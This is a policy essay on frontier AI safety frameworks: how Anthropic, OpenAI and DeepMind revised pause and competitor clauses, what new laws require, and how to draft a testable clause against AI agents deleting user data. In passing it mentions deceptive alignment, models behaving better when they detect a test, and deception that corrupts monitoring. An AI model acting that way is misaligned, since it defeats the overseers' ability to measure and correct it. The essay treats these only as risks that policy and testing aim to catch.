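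METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Each company writes its own framework, mostly checks its own compliance, and can change the wording without a committee vote when its leaders agree.

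### What a framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before release and strong security against theft during development.

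A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for a model at this level even if it never releases the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical safeguards, so the required response was to "halt further development" until it had. An internal group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

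Companies test their models only at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) therefore called for testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to make each test trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a third below the danger point. The policy kept this margin for a year, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). The October 2024 version dropped the figure, and the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin and that its methods could not confidently predict it.

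### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. It promised that if a test showed a model was close to the next level and the safeguards for that level were not ready, it would stop training the model until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one stated exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before using that exception.

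Anthropic said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would judge the danger of its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, so a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

The table sets that text beside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July:

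| Subject | September 2023 (v1.0) | May 2025 (v2.2) | July 2026 (v3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training until they are | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete it. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals without safeguards | No excuse for Anthropic | May justify lower safeguards | The main reason for dropping the general duty |
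| Regular assessment | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase or six months | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Next safety level | Define its tests before training models at the current level | No such commitment | No fixed list of controls for future levels |
| Outside checks | Publish test results where possible | Expert advice and a yearly review of procedure | Also outside review of Risk Reports, compulsory in some cases |

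Anthropic changed its framework's clause on rivals before it changed its promise to pause. By 2025, footnote 17 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The footnote made the promise to pause conditional, but it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

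Other clauses changed shortly before they would have mattered:

- On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May.
- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.
- On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that triggered extra duties. Two weeks later the rewrite removed that threshold. The new one for research requires a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

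This timing is consistent with a company relaxing clauses just before they become burdensome, but also with engineers learning what a clause demands only when they have to meet it. Anthropic gave a reason each time. For the change on insiders, it argued that the weapons misuse it feared would come from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a stolen model. The March update also added a threshold for biological weapons, and the rewrite has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work.

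One strict commitment survived the rewrite, Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic was already running them, so keeping the promise required no pause.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) gave three main reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

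If Anthropic declared after testing that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow.

Second, nobody could meet the requirements in time. The upper levels implied protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it that soon without halting development, possibly for years. The goal was also too far out of reach to motivate staff. By contrast, the ASL-3 goal of resisting "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, was difficult but achievable,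 and he credits the old policy with getting many departments to work on it.

The third reason is that rivals would not stop, and Karnofsky believes some of those close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also does not think a pause would have alarmed governments, because the evidence of danger stays ambiguous for so long. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

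Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the third reason more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Slashdot also reports that the chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as also blaming a shift in policy towards competitiveness and economic growth.

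Karnofsky's first reason is the most important for anyone writing safety clauses, because a severe penalty can distort the measurement that triggers it. New York's smog-check stations had the same problem, since they lost a customer when they failed a car. Anthropic removed the penalty, so it loses less by reporting a dangerous result honestly. It could instead have kept the penalty and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. No established organisation was ready to do that in early 2026. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's choice, but it doesn't make the penalty itself a mistake.

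Anthropic already knew in 2023 that rivals might race ahead, and promised to pause anyway. The prospects for regulation that would bind everyone had since worsened, though Karnofsky says he had known for some time that it was unlikely.

### Clauses tied to what rivals do

The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to act in three situations:

1. Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
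2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will match them, and delay if necessary.
3. A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means the model has passed the new research threshold, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. Since July, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress have slowed so much that overall progress is no faster than before.

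Anthropic's commitments do not require it to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. For example, if five companies have highly capable models, and four have excellent safeguards but the fifth has poor ones, the second commitment does not apply. Anthropic could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to. The commitments also depend on evidence about rivals' models and safeguards, much of which the rivals keep secret.

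OpenAI included its own version of this clause in its April 2025 framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a response to competitive pressure. To make such a change, OpenAI must judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

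The last condition is the most valuable, since Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no such minimum. But that minimum still depends on the least careful company. If one developer halved its safeguards, every company with a clause like OpenAI's could cut its own almost as far, provided it could also argue that doing so added little risk. That argument gets easier to make as the total risk rises, because each company's share looks smaller.

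Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the main changes have mostly added requirements. Version 2.0 covers deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the third version would cover more kinds of risk. In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the required security against misuse to include defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes). Anthropic had weakened its own requirement on sophisticated insiders a year earlier, so competition does not change every requirement in the same direction.

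The same review found the new section on governance thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. DeepMind also has a milder clause about rivals. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies, notes DeepMind's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. That is true where attackers could steal from a less secure rival instead, but a company could also use it to justify spending less on security.

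### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the rule against going ahead when it would be dangerous among the many commitments he says Anthropic has abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI catastrophe, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. A third said that Karnofsky stood to gain a fortune from Anthropic's shares through his wife.

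Karnofsky replied that he had never expected one company to pause alone. METR's first description of these policies included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals did not pause, and Karnofsky had described similar clauses in his earlier writing. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise its policy. Another defender argued that the policies could only have worked by turning into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

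This defence works better for Karnofsky than for Anthropic. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part. The policy's 2023 text also ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too. Readers were right to take this as a promise to pause even if other companies did not, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

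The rewrite was still more honest than some alternatives. Anthropic announced it and explained it at length before any pause was due. It could have kept the pledge on its website and quietly decided that no model ever met the conditions for a pause, which would have been much harder for the public to detect. Under the new policy, if the company uses rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead despite high risk, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve that report.

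The critics have the stronger case about what the episode means for other voluntary promises. Karnofsky wrote that he does not believe any leading AI company will pause or slow significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, a company's promise to stop is weak evidence of what it will do when stopping would hurt its business.

### OpenAI's halt clause meets a real model

OpenAI's clause on Critical capabilities was also tested on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By December, a model called GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public.

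OpenAI may still have followed its framework. It could have written the missing Critical safeguards and met them, concluded after more testing that the model fell short of the threshold, or used the clause about rivals. In each case OpenAI's own leaders would have made the decision. The announcement still counts in the framework's favour, because the company could have kept its doubts private, and making them public made it easier for outsiders to ask what it did next.

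Critics had warned in 2025 that the framework left a great deal to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the previous one, partly because it covered the danger of using misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The 2025 version also dropped the category for dangerously persuasive AI because OpenAI decided that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, since the old Critical level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs.

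### What the law requires

Some governments now require companies to have a safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

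SB 53 makes it harder to ignore a framework but does little to stop a company from weakening one. The company has to give a reason for the change, but SB 53 gives outsiders no way to challenge that reason in court, whereas insurers were able to challenge the airbag repeal. The law also lists subjects a framework must address without setting a minimum level of safety for any of them.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law, which has no such ban. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

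The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Companies that sign it agree to keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art and to record how and why they change them. However, the practices of a few leading companies largely determine what counts as the state of the art, so if they all relaxed a safeguard, the minimum could fall too.

Companies can also separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian law and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. This separation may leave the most demanding commitments in the documents with the least legal protection. Whether a regulator could also enforce the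 voluntary documents will depend on how it interprets the company's public statements.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for outsiders to review its Risk Reports. Review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company says it will avoid teams whose success depends entirely on work for AI companies. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details.

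In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal, because a warning published after a model's release can't protect anyone before then.

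Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic also decides whom to admit, which is a weaker arrangement than Gujarat's random assignment of auditors. METR, then called ARC Evals, also advised Anthropic on its original policy, so it knows the subject well but is judging a scheme it helped design.

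Embedded evaluators could still fix part of the problem that Karnofsky described. A company under pressure to conclude that its model falls below a threshold will find that harder if six outsiders can read the same test results and publicly disagree. For that to work, the evaluators need to see the results before the release decision. The company also needs to have written down the threshold in advance, because if it moves the threshold the month before, the evaluators have nothing to contradict.

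## Writing safety clauses for AI that last

Regulators and outside evaluators both depend on what somebody wrote down beforehand, so the drafting matters a lot. A committee can word a standard to address most of the ways safety clauses lost force in cars, telecoms, medical devices and industrial control. Every remedy has drawbacks, and firms will resist some of the remedies.

A safety clause could be written to stop AI agents with access to a customer's files and accounts from destroying data that nobody asked them to touch.

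### A duty, a number and a dated test

A safety clause needs a test attached. If a standard says only that developers "should take appropriate measures" against unauthorised deletion by an AI agent, a developer could comply by adding one line to the agent's instructions. Changing "should" to "shall" would not be enough, because IPsec was mandatory for years and vendors still left it out when nobody tested for it. Testers also have to examine the product that customers actually get, since mobile operators could buy 5G equipment that supported encryption and then leave the encryption off. They should therefore test the agent with the permissions and safeguards it has in normal use, without extra protection that the developer switches on for the test.

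A mandatory test will burden some firms for no benefit. An agent that only sorts copies of holiday photographs, for example, can't destroy anything important. The IETF's engineers had the same debate about cheap sensors. Exceptions are reasonable if a regulator grants them and publishes the list. Under the IETF's "SHOULD", by contrast, each vendor decided for itself whether to comply, and nobody asked why.

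The clause also needs a number, though numbers can become outdated, as the American seat-back limit did. The committee can reduce this problem by separating the target from the test method. The target might be that the agent destroys data without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. A separate, dated document would set out the kinds of task, the tools the agent can use and the length of each run. When agents gain a new tool, the committee would replace the method and keep the target.

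Updating test methods makes results from different years harder to compare. Testers could run the old and new methods on the same few models and publish both sets of results. This would also show whether a supposedly technical update had made the test easier.

Someone other than the developer should choose the numerical limit. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. If the authority they propose fixed the number before any testing, a developer could not choose one to suit its results.

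### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent destroys data without permission in exactly 1 run in 1,000. The chance that any one run goes well is 0.999, so the chance that n independent runs all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough runs to push that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

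The "rule of three" puts the highest failure rate consistent with a series of failure-free runs at roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3%, or 1 in 34 |
| 299 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

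A developer that reports 100 clean runs has therefore shown only that the failure rate is below about 3%, which could be 30 times the limit. Public test sets do somewhat better but still fall short. Kaur (2026) examined eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on a popular 520-prompt set 59% of the time. Kaur also defends these test sets against critics who consider them worthless, because a few hundred prompts are enough to detect harms that occur in 1% of cases.

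The target of 1 in 1,000 may itself be too loose. If customers start a million runs a day, an agent just inside the limit would destroy data nearly 1,000 times a day. Showing that an agent meets a target of one in a million would take about three million clean runs. For rare catastrophic harms, Kaur concludes that regulators should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other evidence. In the agent's case, a prescriptive requirement would do more good than a huge test. One example is a rule that no agent may have permission to delete the only copy of a file.

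### Counting every attempt

A model exactly at the limit passes the 2,995-run test 5% of the time by luck. If it fails, the developer can run the test again. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A buyer who sees only the successful test cannot know about the other attempts.

The clause should therefore require developers to register each test before it begins and to publish every result. Kaur proposes that developers also register the kinds of harm, the sampling plan and the pass mark in advance. Developers are far from doing this now. In nine safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

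If the committee wants to allow ten attempts, it can make each one harder by requiring about 5,270 clean runs. A borderline model would then have only a 5% chance of passing at least once.

A ban on retests would be unfair to good models. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the limit requires, but it would still fail the 2,995-run test about 26% of the time. A longer test, with 4,742 runs and at most one failure allowed, would pass this agent about 92% of the time and a borderline one still 5% of the time. The developer must choose between the two tests before starting, so that it can't pick whichever one suits the results.

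Developers will also argue that a model they patched after it failed is a new model, and sometimes they'll be right. Testers should then use fresh tasks, because a patch may fix only the tasks the model got wrong. The earlier failure should stay on the public record.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real failures are not independent draws. Testers often write one task and produce ten variants of it, and an agent that copes with one variant will probably cope with the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by

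1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten variants and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 2,995 runs are then worth about 1,576 independent ones, which supports a claim of roughly 1 in 525. The tester would need about 5,700 runs to get back to 1 in 1,000. Kaur notes that the correction is only approximate.

The unit of counting matters too. In its documentation for an older model, Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the company didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so outsiders couldn't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

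Test tasks may also look nothing like ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The prompts may still be useful for testing deliberate attacks, since real attackers may write similar ones, but a clean result on them is little evidence about everyday accidents. For the deletion clause, testers should build tasks from records of real work, with customers' permission. Models also increasingly identify tasks as possible tests, and one that behaves better when it does so can pass every run without being safe in use.

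Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. In Kaur's example, a team's methods break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails to break a model, the failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts. These figures are invented, but they show why a standard should require the team to demonstrate its 90% success rate on a model it knows is unsafe. Developers almost never publish such a check. A hundred linked probes by one expert also count as only one trial.

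### A certificate based on statistics

Levy and Perl's certification scheme estimates how often small changes to an input would make a system fail, without waiting for failures to happen. The tester makes small random changes to an input and records how close the system comes to choosing a wrong answer each time. From the spread of those scores, the tester estimates how often the system would choose a wrong answer, then averages the estimates over many inputs. A regulator without much technical staff could repeat the test after each material update.

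The scheme suits a camera that detects pedestrians better than it does an AI agent. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, but language models' scores often don't when the changes are typing errors. In a comparison on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough to calculate the true figure exactly, the estimates were within 1% of it. That is impressive but far too coarse for a target of one in a billion.

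The scheme's safety margin also needs a lot of data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula it uses, a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million inputs. Counting failures takes 2,995 runs without a failure. For their example of automatic braking, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion and ask for 99% confidence. If that limit applied to each input, the formula would require about 2.3 billion billion inputs. They concede that the formula is conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough. Their idea that an authority should publish the limit first is worth adopting without this test.

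### Scope set by what a system can do

If a clause covers "AI agents", a developer could avoid it by calling its product an assistant. Vehicle categories have created similar gaps. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser to count as a light truck, and the bumper standard never covered SUVs. It would be safer to cover any system that can delete or overwrite a user's data without a person approving each action, whatever its maker calls it.

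Regulators have often measured computing power instead of capability, because a company knows in advance how much it will use in training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* why this measure can mislead. Early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model and once the dominant one. Later stages of training and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important, so a model can be much more capable than its pre-training figure suggests. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by performance, as any model no more than a year behind the best on general tests.

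Their definition misses narrow systems, such as a model trained on biological data that could be dangerous in that field but do poorly on general tests. Defining scope by capability also makes it harder for companies to predict whether a clause applies to them, and a small firm may have to pay for an evaluation to find out. This hardly matters for the deletion clause, because anyone can check a product's permissions to see whether it can delete files. For clauses about weapons or hacking, a committee could use computing power to decide who must run a screening test, and the test result to decide who must meet the other requirements. The committee would need another trigger for specialised models.

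### No approval by resemblance

AI developers release new versions often, so they have a good reason to want an equivalent of the FDA's 510(k) route. The EU's Code of Practice already has criteria for treating a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. If each new model is compared with the latest version, small differences can add up, as they did with the ASR hip.

Suppose an agent destroys data in 1 run in 2,500, well within the limit, and each update raises that rate by a tenth. A test of a few thousand runs could not detect such a small change. After ten updates the rate is 0.0004 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 1 in 960, and the agent exceeds the limit though no single update looked bad.

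The strong form of the clause would require testing every new model in full against the fixed limit. Updates between models could go through a shorter automated test, but testers would compare each one with the last version that passed the full test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that certificates become invalid automatically after a material change, but they admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. They also report that developers sometimes deploy changes before outside testers have access, so a clause that relies on developers to announce their own changes will miss some. Automated checks can help by querying a model regularly and flagging shifts in its behaviour.

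This is one of the more expensive features. A company that updates its agent every week can automate the runs, but people still have to decide, in doubtful cases, whether the agent had permission. A slow test can also reduce safety by delaying a fix, so the clause should let a developer release an urgent fix at once and test it within a few days.

### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues propose a system in which independent auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and the way it makes decisions. They describe four AI Assurance Levels:

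| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company conceals, and dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself |
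| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The cost estimates are rough, but even the highest are small for companies that spend billions on computing.

Only level 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. So the old conflict of interest remains at the two levels that auditors can deliver, where they also rely most on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues know that letting companies choose their auditors has caused trouble elsewhere, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The alternatives they list include funding from insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from large business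 customers. They don't pick one because there is little evidence to compare them.

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence available, and its design is easy to copy. For the deletion clause, a regulator would assign the tester, pay the tester a flat fee from a levy, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the runs, or about 600. Insurers are a weaker choice than a regulator because they care about the losses they cover, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

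The difficulty is a shortage of testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Assigning testers at random means little if only four are qualified, and a sudden legal duty could create a queue like the one that forced Europe to extend its medical device deadlines. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as part-time auditors and creating a body to accredit and inspect auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for company accounts after the Enron scandal. A committee could also phase in the requirement, starting with the few companies whose agents have the most users.

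### Lowering the clause, and looking at it on time

Since the airbag ruling, American agencies have had to justify repealing a safety rule with the evidence in their own files, but a company can rewrite its safety framework with only its leaders' agreement. The clause should therefore bar anyone from lowering the target, narrowing the scope or easing the test without publishing the reasons and data and getting approval from a regulator that has no stake in sales. It should treat postponements the same way, because regulators have found delays much easier to justify than repeals.

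Making safety clauses hard to change protects bad clauses along with good ones. Congress's ban on seat-belt interlocks outlived the anger that produced it, and an AI clause could easily be just as mistaken. It would help if clauses could be tightened faster than they could be loosened, as under the American toy law, where a new edition of the standard takes effect unless the regulator objects. But it isn't always obvious whether a change makes a clause stricter. The same regulator accepted a slightly looser noise limit for toys as no less safe. So the committee should have to report how many models that failed the old test would pass the new one.

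Review dates address the opposite problem, clauses that nobody updates. For agents, reviewing the test method every year and the target every three years seems about right, given how quickly their abilities change. The clause must also specify what happens if a review is late. If the old method lapsed, developers would gain from delay, as they did when Europe's AI standards missed their deadlines. The old method should stay in force, and the regulator should have the power to issue a temporary replacement.

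Frequent reviews take staff time, and each one gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the safety clauses. Large developers can send someone to every meeting, but consumer groups usually can't. Using the testing levy to pay for some outside members would be a cheap remedy.

### What happens to a firm that ignores it

In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text fits on one page and calls for four layers of checks, with evaluators from outside the company and oversight by an independent board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties, so a company that drops the audits next year risks little more than embarrassment. It mentions future laws or regulations,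 which leaves room for firmer requirements.

Refusing a product works better than fining its maker, at least where someone is in a position to refuse it. Browsers nearly eliminated old encryption by refusing to accept it. For AI agents, the obvious place to start is government purchasing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies require audits before they buy AI for health or defence. Large companies could ask for proof of the same audit before giving an agent access to their systems. Some frontier developers sell little to governments, or little to anyone, so there also needs to be a legal power to stop a release.

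A ruinous penalty creates pressure to weaken the test that triggers it, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic. The deletion clause should therefore punish hiding a failure more than failing. A developer whose agent fails would have to fix it and retake the test. A developer that conceals a failed test, or releases an untested agent, would face a fine that grows with its revenue. California's $1 million limit on penalties is too small to deter the largest companies.

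The clause should also state that passing the test does not protect a developer from lawsuits. Carmakers have cited a seat-back limit from 1967 in their defence for decades. Developers will dislike this provision, since legal certainty is one of the main benefits of complying, and some may oppose the whole clause because of it. A compromise would let the certificate count as evidence, as federal law does for carmakers, but only while its test method is in force.

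### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Clauses that excuse a firm because of what its rivals do were common by October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit versions in at least six of thirteen published frameworks. Meta's framework builds such a clause into its thresholds, which apply only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A Meta model could therefore fall below the thresholds because another company has an equally dangerous one.

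The reasoning is that safeguards achieve little when criminals can use a less careful company's model instead. Williams and colleagues point out how much this takes for granted:

- The criminals know that the other model is dangerous.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

The argument fails altogether for accidents, because a second careless agent destroys its own customers' data whatever the first one does. Companies also can't see most of their rivals' safeguards, and they have a commercial reason to underrate them. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its maintenance rules by pointing out that a competitor had more crashes.

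One careless company can then set the level for everybody, or many small relaxations can add up. If six companies each relaxed their safeguards three times, and each step raised the total risk by 5%, the total would end up 2.4 times as high.

Concerns about competition are also fair. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

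An economic model supports common safety rules over restraint by a single company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each company gains customers by arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan takes the 75% as an assumption from a published scenario and also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable system is finished. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the advantage of a common rule over one company's restraint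 would probably hold under different assumptions.

A clause can respond to competitive pressure without letting each company decide alone to relax its safeguards. A developer that wants relief because of a rival would first have to give its evidence to the regulator. The regulator would then call in every company the clause covers, including the rival, and try to get the weaker one to strengthen its safeguards. No company could relax its own in the meantime. If that failed within, say, 60 days, the regulator could allow a temporary relaxation with a fixed minimum and an end date. Browser makers did something similar when they all dropped old encryption on one agreed timetable.

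A regulator should run these meetings because competitors who meet in private may agree to do less, as German carmakers did over the exhaust-cleaning fluid in their diesel cars. The approach is weaker if a rival in another country ignores the invitation. The regulator could still keep that company's product out of the home market, but the clause would have little effect on what it sells elsewhere.

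### A weak clause and a strong one

These are two versions of the same requirement. The numbers and time limits in the strong one are illustrative.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Developers should take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised deletion of data. | A developer shall not release a covered system until it passes the test. |
| Scope | AI agents | Any system that can delete or overwrite a user's data without a person approving each action |
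| Target | An acceptable level of risk | Fewer than 1 run in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Test | The developer's own evaluation | The current dated method: 2,995 independent runs with no failure, or 4,742 with at most one. The developer chooses beforehand and publishes every attempt. |
| New versions | A fresh evaluation if the system differs substantially from the last one | The full test for each new model; a short test for each update, against the last version that passed in full |
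| Tester | Any qualified firm the developer hires | The regulator assigns the tester and pays it from a levy. A second team repeats a fifth of the runs. |
| Changes | The committee may revise the clause. | Lowering or delaying it takes published reasons and the regulator's approval. |
| Review | When necessary | The method every year and the target every three years; the old text applies until a new one is ready |
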